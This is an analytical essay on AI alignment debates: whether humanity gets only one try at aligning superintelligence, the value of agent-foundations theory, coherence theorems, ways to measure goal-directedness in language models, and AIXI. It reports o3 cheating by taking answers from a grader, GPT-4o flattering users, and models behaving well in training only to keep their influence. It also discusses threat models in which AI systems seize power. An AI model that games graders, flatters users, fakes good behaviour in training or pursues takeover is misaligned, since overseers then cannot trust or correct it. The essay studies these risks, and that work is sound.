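Yudkowsky (2026) defends the claim that people will lose the ability to intervene in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people). One of his examples is Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. NASA's engineers had built it to accept new software by radio so that they could fix such problems. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a correction. An AI system could similarly go wrong in a way that stops its developers from correcting it.

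*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) makes the premise more exact. The critical moment comes when AI first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. People are safe until then because AI can't take over, but afterwards they are safe only if it doesn't choose to. A single system might have this advantage, or several might have it together, either by coordinating or by each seizing power at around the same time without coordinating. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single system could ever take over, but the rest of the world may come to rely on other AI systems for its defence, and those might join in the takeover.

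Having only one attempt doesn't make failure likely. Carlsmith notes that someone drinking from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned. Yudkowsky also cites the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. Germany got around them in 1940 by invading through the Ardennes forest, and France could not go back and fortify it. But as a commenter on the essay points out, Germany also had only one attempt at that invasion, and it succeeded.

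So a lot depends on how much people can learn beforehand. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of wrongly concluding from this that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments. Yudkowsky calls that a misreading and says the problem is whether they will learn enough. He doubts it mainly because every safe experiment uses an AI system that can't kill its makers, and a system that could kill them may behave differently. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

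Christiano answers that developers don't have to make such a big jump, because they can keep training a system as its capability gradually increases. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* applies this to actual models, arguing that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as developers can get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then on to the next model.

One commenter on that post objects that danger can rise suddenly even when capability rises gradually. Suppose a model is 50 points below the level at which it could escape its developers' control, and it gains one point a month. For 50 months it poses no danger and passes every safety test, and then the danger starts to climb. Those results are weak evidence about the next month unless the tests measure something that changes before the model reaches the threshold.

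Developers might notice deception in time to respond, because AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it. METR caught o3 cheating, and OpenAI soon noticed GPT-4o's flattery. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bases a strategy on this hope, arguing that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they can't solve alignment. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* replies that Anthropic's checks rely substantially on its models being unable to hide misalignment, so the checks become less reliable as the models improve.

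People also have to act on the warnings. Christiano is fairly optimistic about what experiments can teach, but he worries that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. Early failures are a good reply to the claim that researchers have no feedback to learn from, but they don't show that warnings will continue until mistakes can no longer be corrected, or that companies will heed them.

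Getting through the first critical try isn't the end of the danger either, since developers may go on to build still more powerful systems. Suppose the risks are independent and the *n*th attempt has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of ending in disaster, so that the risk falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving *N* attempts is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *N*/(*N* + 1) = 1/(*N* + 1),

which shrinks towards zero. If the risk instead falls as 1/(*n* + 1)², the chance of surviving never drops below one half, however many attempts there are. Safety therefore has to improve quickly, and improvement alone is not enough.

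### Building without understanding

Engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could explain why. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines in 1824. Metallurgists developed excellent alloys long before they could predict an alloy's crystal structure. Engineers and metallurgists made many mistakes, but they found and fixed enough of them to produce useful machines and metals.

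The usual reply is that a recipe is reliable only under conditions in which someone has already tried it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle that reportedly lacked brakes and ran into a wall. People had used steam pumps for decades without learning about brakes, because pumps stay in place. Yudkowsky imagines a more dangerous case, in which metallurgists refine uranium and pile up bricks of it in a city to heat people's homes. They see no harm from the first bricks and decline to speculate about a larger pile, but only someone who understands chain reactions would know to stop.

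Nuclear power also provides an awkward example for supporters of theory. Yudkowsky notes that the designers of the Chernobyl reactor had a written theory, based on first principles, of why it should not explode. According to a commenter on his essay, at least two people had also calculated how it could explode under the same conditions in which it later did. The authorities thought the technical fix too expensive and told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control system did not display the number operators needed to do so. If that account is right, the necessary theory existed and people failed to use it.

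Supporters do not have to claim that theory is enough, or even that it is strictly necessary. Like Beth with her rockets, Yudkowsky says that MIRI never expected mathematics to guarantee safety. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* grants that ordinary science could solve alignment given 100 years and unlimited retries. On this view, theory is valuable because it could replace some of the retries. Savery's successors didn't need Carnot, since they could keep building engines until one worked well. The claim that designers need an account of reasoning is therefore much stronger if people have only one attempt.

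The kind of understanding they need is also open to question. They might first need to find out how training shapes a neural network, and an account of how an agent ought to reason might not reveal that.

### How wide is the target?

A design with many mistakes might still be safe if a wide enough range of designs behave well. Christiano has argued that even a very vague understanding of people is enough for an AI system to infer that they don't want it to kill them. In his view, many interpretations of human preferences are close enough to the right one that a system with any of them will ask users what they want and won't manipulate them, so it will tend to correct its remaining errors and move towards the right interpretation.

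Christiano adds an analogy with breeding. He expects that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably have those traits throughout the current range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the process carefully, it might break down only far beyond that range.

Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence would understand what people want, and that the danger lies in what it wants. o3 is a small example of the difference. It could tell that its plan went against the user's intentions and cheated anyway. The target may be wide for an AI system that is trying to help but has a poor idea of how, and much narrower for developers trying to produce a system that wants to help. Christiano allows for this, saying that a bad outcome requires either a very poor model of what people want or an important mistake in the underlying framework.

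Christiano also gives a reason why such a mistake would be hard to detect. He expects that, beyond some level of capability, AI systems with a very wide range of motivations would behave well in training because doing so preserves their influence. Developers could then learn little from good behaviour in training about which motivation they had produced. This argument supports the worry about small mistakes better than the example of C does, but it applies only to systems capable enough to reason about their own training.

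### Adding up the mistakes

Dewey's third step says that minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, which is stronger than the argument requires. If a design contains *n* independent mistakes and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 20 mistakes and each has a 5 per cent chance:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

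Each mistake is probably harmless, but the chance that all of them are is only 36 per cent. If a theory prevented half the mistakes, the chance of no catastrophe would rise to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

Other methods could work just as well as theory. Testing that found and fixed ten of the 20 mistakes in time would also raise the chance to 60 per cent, and so would safeguards that left all 20 in place but halved the danger of each. The premises about mistakes therefore support lowering the risk somehow, but they favour theory only if the other methods fall short.

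The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, and the result depends heavily on how they are related. The next table compares four made-up cases.

| How the mistakes are related | No catastrophe with 20 mistakes | No catastrophe with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 5% chance | 36% | 60% |
| Equal chances that every mistake has a 1% or a 9% risk | 48% | 65% |
| One shared cause, with a 5% chance of making them all catastrophic | 95% | 95% |
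| Harmless alone, but each pair has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe | 39% | 80% |

In the second case, nobody knows how forgiving the problem is. The average risk per mistake is still 5 per cent, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is higher than in the independent case because the dangers tend to occur together.

If the mistakes share a single cause, preventing half of them achieves nothing, but understanding the cause could remove the whole danger. This case is closest to what Soares hoped for when he said that basic research would help with many failures at once. Supporters of theory should therefore not rely too much on the case where mistakes are independent, which makes the danger look large but also makes theory look like just one of several ways to reduce the number of mistakes.

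The last case resembles Viking 1, where a faulty update was fatal because it also broke the means of repairing it. Twenty mistakes form 190 pairs and ten form only 45, so here preventing half of them removes about three-quarters of the dangerous combinations. (The calculation treats the pairs as independent of each other.)

### Four uses for a theory

Dewey's argument leaves open what a "satisfying account" would look like and what people would do with it. The four cases that Rice and Manheim distinguish amount to four possible uses, each with its own defenders:

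| Use | What the research has to provide | Who has defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insights that help with safety | Wei Dai, for decision theory |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a finished theory | Yudkowsky, Soares, Rob Bensinger and Abram Demski |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI system that people understand | Demski, who expects it to be possible |
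| Prediction | A theory that lets people understand any advanced AI system they are given | John Wentworth |

The incidental utility argument is the easiest to defend, but it doesn't show that agent foundations deserves priority over other research. Rice and Manheim present each of the other arguments as a claim that agent foundations is the most important kind of safety research and that alignment is hopeless without it.

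Logical notation makes the gap between the last two uses plain. Let *P*(*x*) mean that people can understand and predict the advanced AI system *x* to a satisfactory degree. Precise specification requires a theory for which

∃*x* *P*(*x*): there exists a system that people understand.

Prediction requires one for which

∀*x* *P*(*x*): people understand every system.

The first is far easier to achieve, because researchers can choose the system and design it to be understandable. But such a system makes the world safer only if developers use it instead of the alternatives, so it has to be competitive or governments have to require it.

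*Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), the blog post that became Rice and Manheim's paper, prompted replies from several people in the debate. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought that deconfusion and precise specification sounded roughly right, but he didn't expect anyone to have a theory of every agent while AGI was still new. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was enthusiastic about deconfusion but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

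Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought prediction too ambitious and cited Rice's theorem. The theorem is that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever print the word "yes".

The theorem rules out a perfect test for every possible program, but Wentworth wants something less exact. He compares it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that work on the limited range of programs developers produce. Kosoy still seems right that a theory would need some constraints on an agent's design, so "every system" probably overstates even what Wentworth needs.

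Kosoy proposed ranking the goals by how strong a guarantee each offers. The best plan has a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and either a proof that the algorithm is aligned or evidence as solid as that behind modern cryptography. The next best has a proof only for an impractical algorithm, plus informal reasons to think a practical one resembles it. The weakest has rigorous models of all the ways things can go wrong and informal arguments that a particular algorithm avoids them. She thinks a sane civilisation would wait for the best plan, but ours should use whichever plan is best at the time when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore.

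### What has to be true

Rice and Manheim combine the cases into a single logical expression. With a letter for each claim, it is

M and L and (D or (F and U) or R),

where:

- M is that AI safety matters;
- L is that research on making machine learning safe is unlikely to succeed;
- D is that even an imprecise theory would help to align AGI;
- F is that researchers can find a precise theory;
- U is that people could use a precise theory to help align AGI;
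- R is that researchers can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

A critic who denies M or L needs no further objection. A critic who accepts both has to reject D, R and at least one of F and U. Rohin Shah rejects F, and he doubts that the imprecise theories he expects from MIRI would help much with the systems companies build. Dewey's doubts were mainly about U. The brackets also explain why the two sides so often talk past each other, since a good objection to precise theories doesn't apply to someone who only wants to be less confused.

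The argument also requires that people can use the theory and that they do so in time, but the expression leaves out both conditions. R is only the claim that researchers can find a predictive theory, and a theory that took centuries to apply to a single system would be no help. Researchers have to find the theory, and developers have to apply it, before someone builds a system that people can't correct.

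L may also be too strong. A commenter on *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* suggests starting with all the research that mainstream AI developers will have finished by the time they can build AGI, and asking what is the smallest addition that would let them align it. Agent foundations could be an urgent part of that addition without being all of it. In that case, machine learning research could be both successful and essential, and supporters of theory would only have to show that it isn't enough by itself.

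## What makes a system goal-directed

A theory of agents has to apply to some systems and not others. If it covered rocks as well as chess programs, researchers could learn very little from it about chess programs. The obvious definition, borrowed from expected utility theory, is too broad. It counts a system as an agent if it acts as if it were maximising a utility function, and every system does this for some utility function.

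### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah made this point in 2018. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, takes a system whose action is known for every possible history and defines

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pizza drone breaks and circles a car park until its battery dies. It still maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does at each moment and 0 to anything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says more simply that, whatever a system did, some utility function ranks that history above all others. For example, a rock lying in a field maximises the utility of lying there.

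These utility functions are useless for prediction, because nobody can write one down without already knowing what the system will do. One way to avoid them is to let utility depend only on the system's final state. Wentworth and Lorell's *a simple toy coherence theorem* proves that if a system's choices between final states never contradict each other, the states can be numbered so that the system always ends in the highest-numbered one it can reach. No such numbering exists for a drone that picks the roof over the garden from one starting point and the garden over the roof from another. But the result covers only a toy setting without chance, and it rules out behaviour only because it ignores how the system reached its final state.

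### Money pumps

Many people in AI safety have hoped for a stronger argument, in which any capable agent must maximise expected utility because it would otherwise throw away things it values. The standard illustration is a money pump, and Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* discusses one with pizza toppings.

Suppose Ann prefers pineapple to onion, mushroom to pineapple, and onion to mushroom, each strongly enough to pay a dollar to swap. She has an onion pizza and $10. She pays $1 to swap it for pineapple, then $1 for mushroom, then $1 for onion. She now has the pizza she started with and $7, and the seller can repeat the same trades.

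This pump works on Ann only if she considers the offers one at a time. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws a similar series of penny trades as a decision tree, which shows what happens if she looks ahead. Ann knows that if she holds the mushroom pizza, she will pay to swap it for onion. If she accepts the second offer, she will therefore end up with onion and $7, but she could stop at pineapple with $9. So she stops after one trade, having paid a dollar for a pizza she likes better. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has designed pumps meant to work even on agents that know every offer in advance.

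Money pumps are supposed to support the four conditions, or axioms, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In exact form, for any lotteries X, Y and Z, they are:

- **Completeness:** the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it strictly prefers X to Y, then for any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1 it strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z.
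- **Continuity:** if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

The theorem also holds in reverse, so no utility function can represent an agent that violates any of the four. Ann violates transitivity.

### Thornley's objection

Arbital describes the pizza argument as one of "a large family of coherence theorems". The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denies that any such theorems exist. He disputes the claim that an agent will pursue a dominated strategy in at least some situation unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

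Thornley goes through the theorems people usually cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Leonard Savage's later one link axioms to expected utility and don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it directly concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

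Completeness is the axiom Thornley thinks an advanced AI system might well violate. You might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, an extra dollar would make you prefer the egg, just as it would make you prefer one of two identical piles of banknotes. But you might still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. He calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one has incomplete preferences.

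Such agents can be money-pumped too. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. Someone offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent has no reason to refuse. They then offer the egg alone in exchange for the album, and the agent again has no reason to refuse, so it can end up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

It also had no reason to accept, and Thornley uses this. Suppose the agent follows the rule that once it has turned down an option, it never chooses anything it ranks strictly below that option. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it can't take the egg alone, so it keeps the album. By its own preferences it loses nothing, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

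If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which offers are coming, the rule never makes it act against a preference, and no money pump for completeness can exploit it. Suppose the rule forbids B because the agent earlier turned down something better, A, and the only alternative to B is C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that knew which offers were coming would have taken A in the first place, so it would never face this choice.

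John Wentworth earlier suggested a different rule, under which an agent trades only for something strictly better. This also keeps the agent from losing the dollar, but it can make the agent miss a free gain. An agent that has only the egg would refuse to trade it for the album, even if it could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar.

### How good are the replies?

Many of the comments under Thornley's post concern the title. One reader compares it to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because their assumptions sometimes fail. The complaint about the wording is fair, since von Neumann and Morgenstern did prove a theorem about coherent preferences. But it doesn't affect the substance of the post, because the argument about AI needs the specific claim and none of the cited theorems establishes it.

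Another reply is that decision theory concerns what agents do, and that an agent following Thornley's rule will look as if its preferences were complete. If it swaps the egg and dollar for the album and then keeps the album, it behaves as if it valued the album at least as highly. However, its choices in one series of offers don't show what it would choose if simply offered the album or the egg. Thornley adds that an observer can't make any predictions without first deciding what the preferences are about. For example, Ann's behaviour looks foolish if she cares about pizzas but sensible if she enjoys trading.

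The practical objections seem stronger. The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, which takes resources. It also works only where the agent can refuse, and as one commenter points out, a sheep can't refuse to be eaten by a wolf. But complete preferences also require resources. A system might have gaps in its preferences because comparing every option would take too much computation, or because its developers trained it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

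Thornley is right about the theorems. Agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid sure losses, so avoiding sure losses doesn't prove that an agent maximises expected utility. Expected utility maximisation may still be a good approximation for many capable systems, but that has to be shown some other way.

Even a fully coherent agent needn't pursue goals in the worrying sense, as the circling drone shows. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's conclusion, using "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Defenders of the coherence arguments also argue that training will tend to remove a preference for running in circles, because developers usually reward results and a system that runs in circles gets poor ones. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to pursue outcomes,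 and Shah agrees that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. But it depends on what developers reward and very little on the axioms.

### Four tests for agency

If the axioms can't pick out agents, we might identify them by how we can predict their behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a system: from its physics, from its design, or from the assumption that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He called the last the intentional stance, and thought people are justified in taking it whenever it helps them predict. Several researchers have tried to turn his idea into mathematics.

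**Agents and devices.** Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is an agent, it is pursuing some goal, with occasional random errors. If it is a device, it just maps inputs to outputs. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)].

Suppose a mouse turns towards cheese ten times out of ten. An agent that wants cheese but errs 10 per cent of the time would do this with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A device that turns at random would do it with probability 1/1,024, so the behaviour is about 357 times as likely from the agent. But a device that always turns towards the stronger smell would do it every time, so the behaviour is nearly three times as likely from that device as from the agent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how plausible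 each hypothesis was beforehand. Orseau and colleagues give simpler goals a higher prior probability. This also deals with the rock, since a goal that merely lists everything a system did is rarely simple.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) identify agents by asking whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. If someone rewired the maze so that turning left led to the cheese on the right, a mouse that wanted cheese would learn to turn left. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that this method needs someone to label in advance which parts of a causal model describe how the world works, so the same mouse can count as an agent or not, depending on the labels.

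**Maximum entropy goal-directedness.** MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of their own, MEG, which is a matter of degree. The idea is to see how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation, and for a utility function U,

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log 1/*n* ) ].

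The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, each with *n* options, and the expectation is over the agent's actual behaviour. The maximum is over a set of model policies π′. For each level of success at U, the set contains the most random policy that achieves it, so these policies include no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and competence.

Take a mouse that goes towards cheese 80 per cent of the time, with utility +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model also picks the right direction with probability 0.8. With natural logarithms, its average log-probability is

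0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 and a coin flip scores ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. MEG is 0.69 for a mouse that always finds the cheese and 0 for one that turns at random. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 per cent of the time also has a MEG of 0.19, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

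Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal than success at a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG for the best policy in a small grid where the agent must reach a goal area beside a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. The triviality problem returns if the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score. They avoid this by using utility functions that depend on other variables, such as where the agent ends up.

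### A thermostat, a chess program, a bacterium and a language model

The tests give different answers for familiar systems:

| | Does assuming a goal help prediction? | Agent or device? | Does it adapt if its actions have new effects? | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A little, but its wiring is as easy to understand | Device | No | The maximum for an on/off choice, 0.69 each time |
| Chess program | Enormously | Agent | Yes, if it searches ahead using the new rules | Up to 3.4 per move with 30 legal moves |
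| Bacterium | For its general direction, not each turn | Probably a device | Not within its lifetime | Tiny per turn, but it adds up |
| Language model | Often, when it works on a task | Unclear | Partly | Trivial for its own text, otherwise depends on the outcome chosen |

The thermostat is the most awkward case. It switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, which is exactly what someone who wanted a steady temperature would do, so MEG gives it the maximum score. But if an electrician connects it to an air conditioner by mistake, it will keep cooling a cold room, because it still switches on whenever the room is cold.

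*E. coli* is similar. It swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often when the food concentration is rising. Suppose this makes it head the right way 60 per cent of the time. Its MEG is then only 0.02 per decision, but over 1,000 decisions the total reaches 20, which is overwhelming evidence against pure chance. Yet *E. coli* also swims towards chemicals that resemble food but that it can't digest. Evolution could correct this over many generations, so Kenton's test may give a different result for the whole lineage than for one cell.

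A chess program that searches ahead will change its moves if its programmer changes the rules, whereas one that plays from a table of memorised moves won't, even if the two played identically before. The MEG figure for chess is an upper limit, because computing the actual score requires knowing the effects of best play, and chess is far too large to work those out.

Kenton's question seems the most relevant to alignment. People worry about AI systems that find new ways to reach an outcome when the old ones stop working, as o3 did when it took the answer from the grader. A thermostat can't do that, even if its goal predicts its behaviour well. But answering Kenton's question requires changing the system's environment and observing how it responds, so a single record of past behaviour may not be enough.

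### Measuring language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether models use the abilities they have. A model that fails a task may lack the skill or may not be trying, and a test of performance alone can't separate these. Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

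In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well the model could estimate heights, then simulated the towers it would build if it used that skill fully.

With five blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the tallest pair is 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17.3 cm, but the towers it builds average 16.5 cm. Then GD = (16.5 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.65.

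The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most models scored below 1, the score for making full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results on some tasks were consistent with a score of 1. Models often took too few measurements. Those that measured a block carefully when that was the whole task became careless when it was only the first step of a larger one. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat.

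The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests they reflect something about the models and not just the blocks. But developers have long since replaced all eight models, and the method works only for tasks that split neatly into subtasks. A reader in a forum discussion of the *GDM paper* adds that the benchmark already looks saturated, and that scheming would need a different kind of goal-directedness, closer to reasoning about means and ends. That seems right, because GD measures diligence at a task someone else has set, and a high score doesn't show whether a model has aims of its own.

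In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such aims by asking models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. They reported that larger models' choices fit a single utility function better than smaller models' did. This is evidence about coherence, but a model can express consistent preferences and still act differently, much as o3 cheated on a task while disowning its plan.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. They had it move through text mazes one step at a time, with the whole map in view, and ran it ten times on each of 300 random grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and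 the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

Further experiments come close to Kenton's test. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. This was a small weakness, since only about 3 per cent of its moves were wrong. In another grid with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

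The model mostly adapted when the key lost its purpose, but remained somewhat attracted to it. Assuming that the model was only trying to reach the goal would predict nearly all of its behaviour, but not this attraction. Someone who knew that the model had learned from human text, where keys usually matter, might have expected it.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, and a substantial share of its apparent mistakes were consistent with errors in the map. From behaviour alone, these mistakes would have looked like lapses in pursuing the goal.

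### Is there a fact about what a system's goal is?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of its examples about MEG, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that doesn't may both wander at random in a maze without cheese, and MEG gives both a score of 0. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this result because they treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that certain variables provide, and a maze without cheese provides none.

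Goal-directedness is harder to assess when agents interact. If two mice are racing for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations quickly become intractable, and they prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents.

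They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because the tasks only involved separating synthetic clouds of points. Arghal and colleagues had more success using a network's activity while it was working, but they mainly decoded a map and a plan, and they already knew the goal because they had set it.

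Rajcic and Søgaard's best argument is that the same behaviour can fit several goals that differ only in detail. A mouse that heads for cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same behaviour until someone offers it bread. Alignment often depends on distinctions this fine. "Write a fast kernel" and "write a kernel that the grader times as fast" call for the same behaviour until the model finds a way to fool the grader. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in observed situations, and they suggest changing those situations to separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them. That would rule out many candidates, but only where someone has thought of a situation in which the goals predict different behaviour.

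## Models of ideal agents and where they break down

Working out a system's goal from its behaviour is hard partly because nobody knows the goal beforehand. Theorists can instead define an agent with a known goal and unlimited computing power, and ask what it would mean to pursue that goal as well as possible. Such an ideal agent is meant to be a simplified model for AI, as Newton's cannonball is for rocketry. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

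### AIXI

At each step, AIXI takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. It doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can by the final step, *m*. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, present, its choice at step *k* is

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × W,

where W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), summed over every program *q* for which U(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ.

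The formula is easiest to read from the end:

- U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Given a program *q* and the agent's actions, it prints observations and rewards, so each program is a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds.
- ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program half that, so simple environments start out more probable. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in 1964.
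- W is the total weight of the programs that print a particular history. Programs that contradict what AIXI has already seen drop out, which is how it learns.
- *r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ before the bracket averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action at that point. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. This is like Shannon's chess tree, with an average over possible worlds in place of the opponent's best reply.

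Suppose AIXI faces two levers and only two programs still fit its observations. In both, the left lever pays 1. The right lever always pays 0 according to a 10-bit program and always pays 3 according to a 12-bit one. The shorter program weighs four times as much, so the probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. With one pull left, the right lever is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and AIXI pulls the left. With three pulls left, it can try the right lever once and then use whichever is better:

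Left every time: 3

Right first: 0.8 × (0 + 1 + 1) + 0.2 × (3 + 3 + 3) = 3.4

So AIXI experiments when it has enough time left to use what it learns. Nobody had to add curiosity to the formula.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with the weights above. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, as a chess program would in its first game against an opponent that had to learn the rules. Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as this weighted average, so AIXI has the highest possible score.

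This settles what ideal learning and planning would look like for an agent that stands outside its environment and receives its reward from someone else. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the optimality result is close to true by definition, since AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this average. Hutter's survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), calls the theory complete because, unlike Bayesian statistics, it doesn't leave the choice of prior open. That is a little overstated, because somebody still has to choose the universal computer, and a bad choice can make absurd worlds very short to describe. If most of the weight goes to worlds where any departure from a certain routine permanently ends reward, AIXI will follow the routine and never discover its mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses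 such "dogmatic beliefs" as an unsolved problem for this whole family of agents.

No computer can run AIXI. Calculating W requires determining which programs will eventually print the observed history and which will run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes a variant that considers only programs up to a set length and stops each one after a set time. This variant is computable but hopelessly slow, since there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits.

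### An agent inside its world

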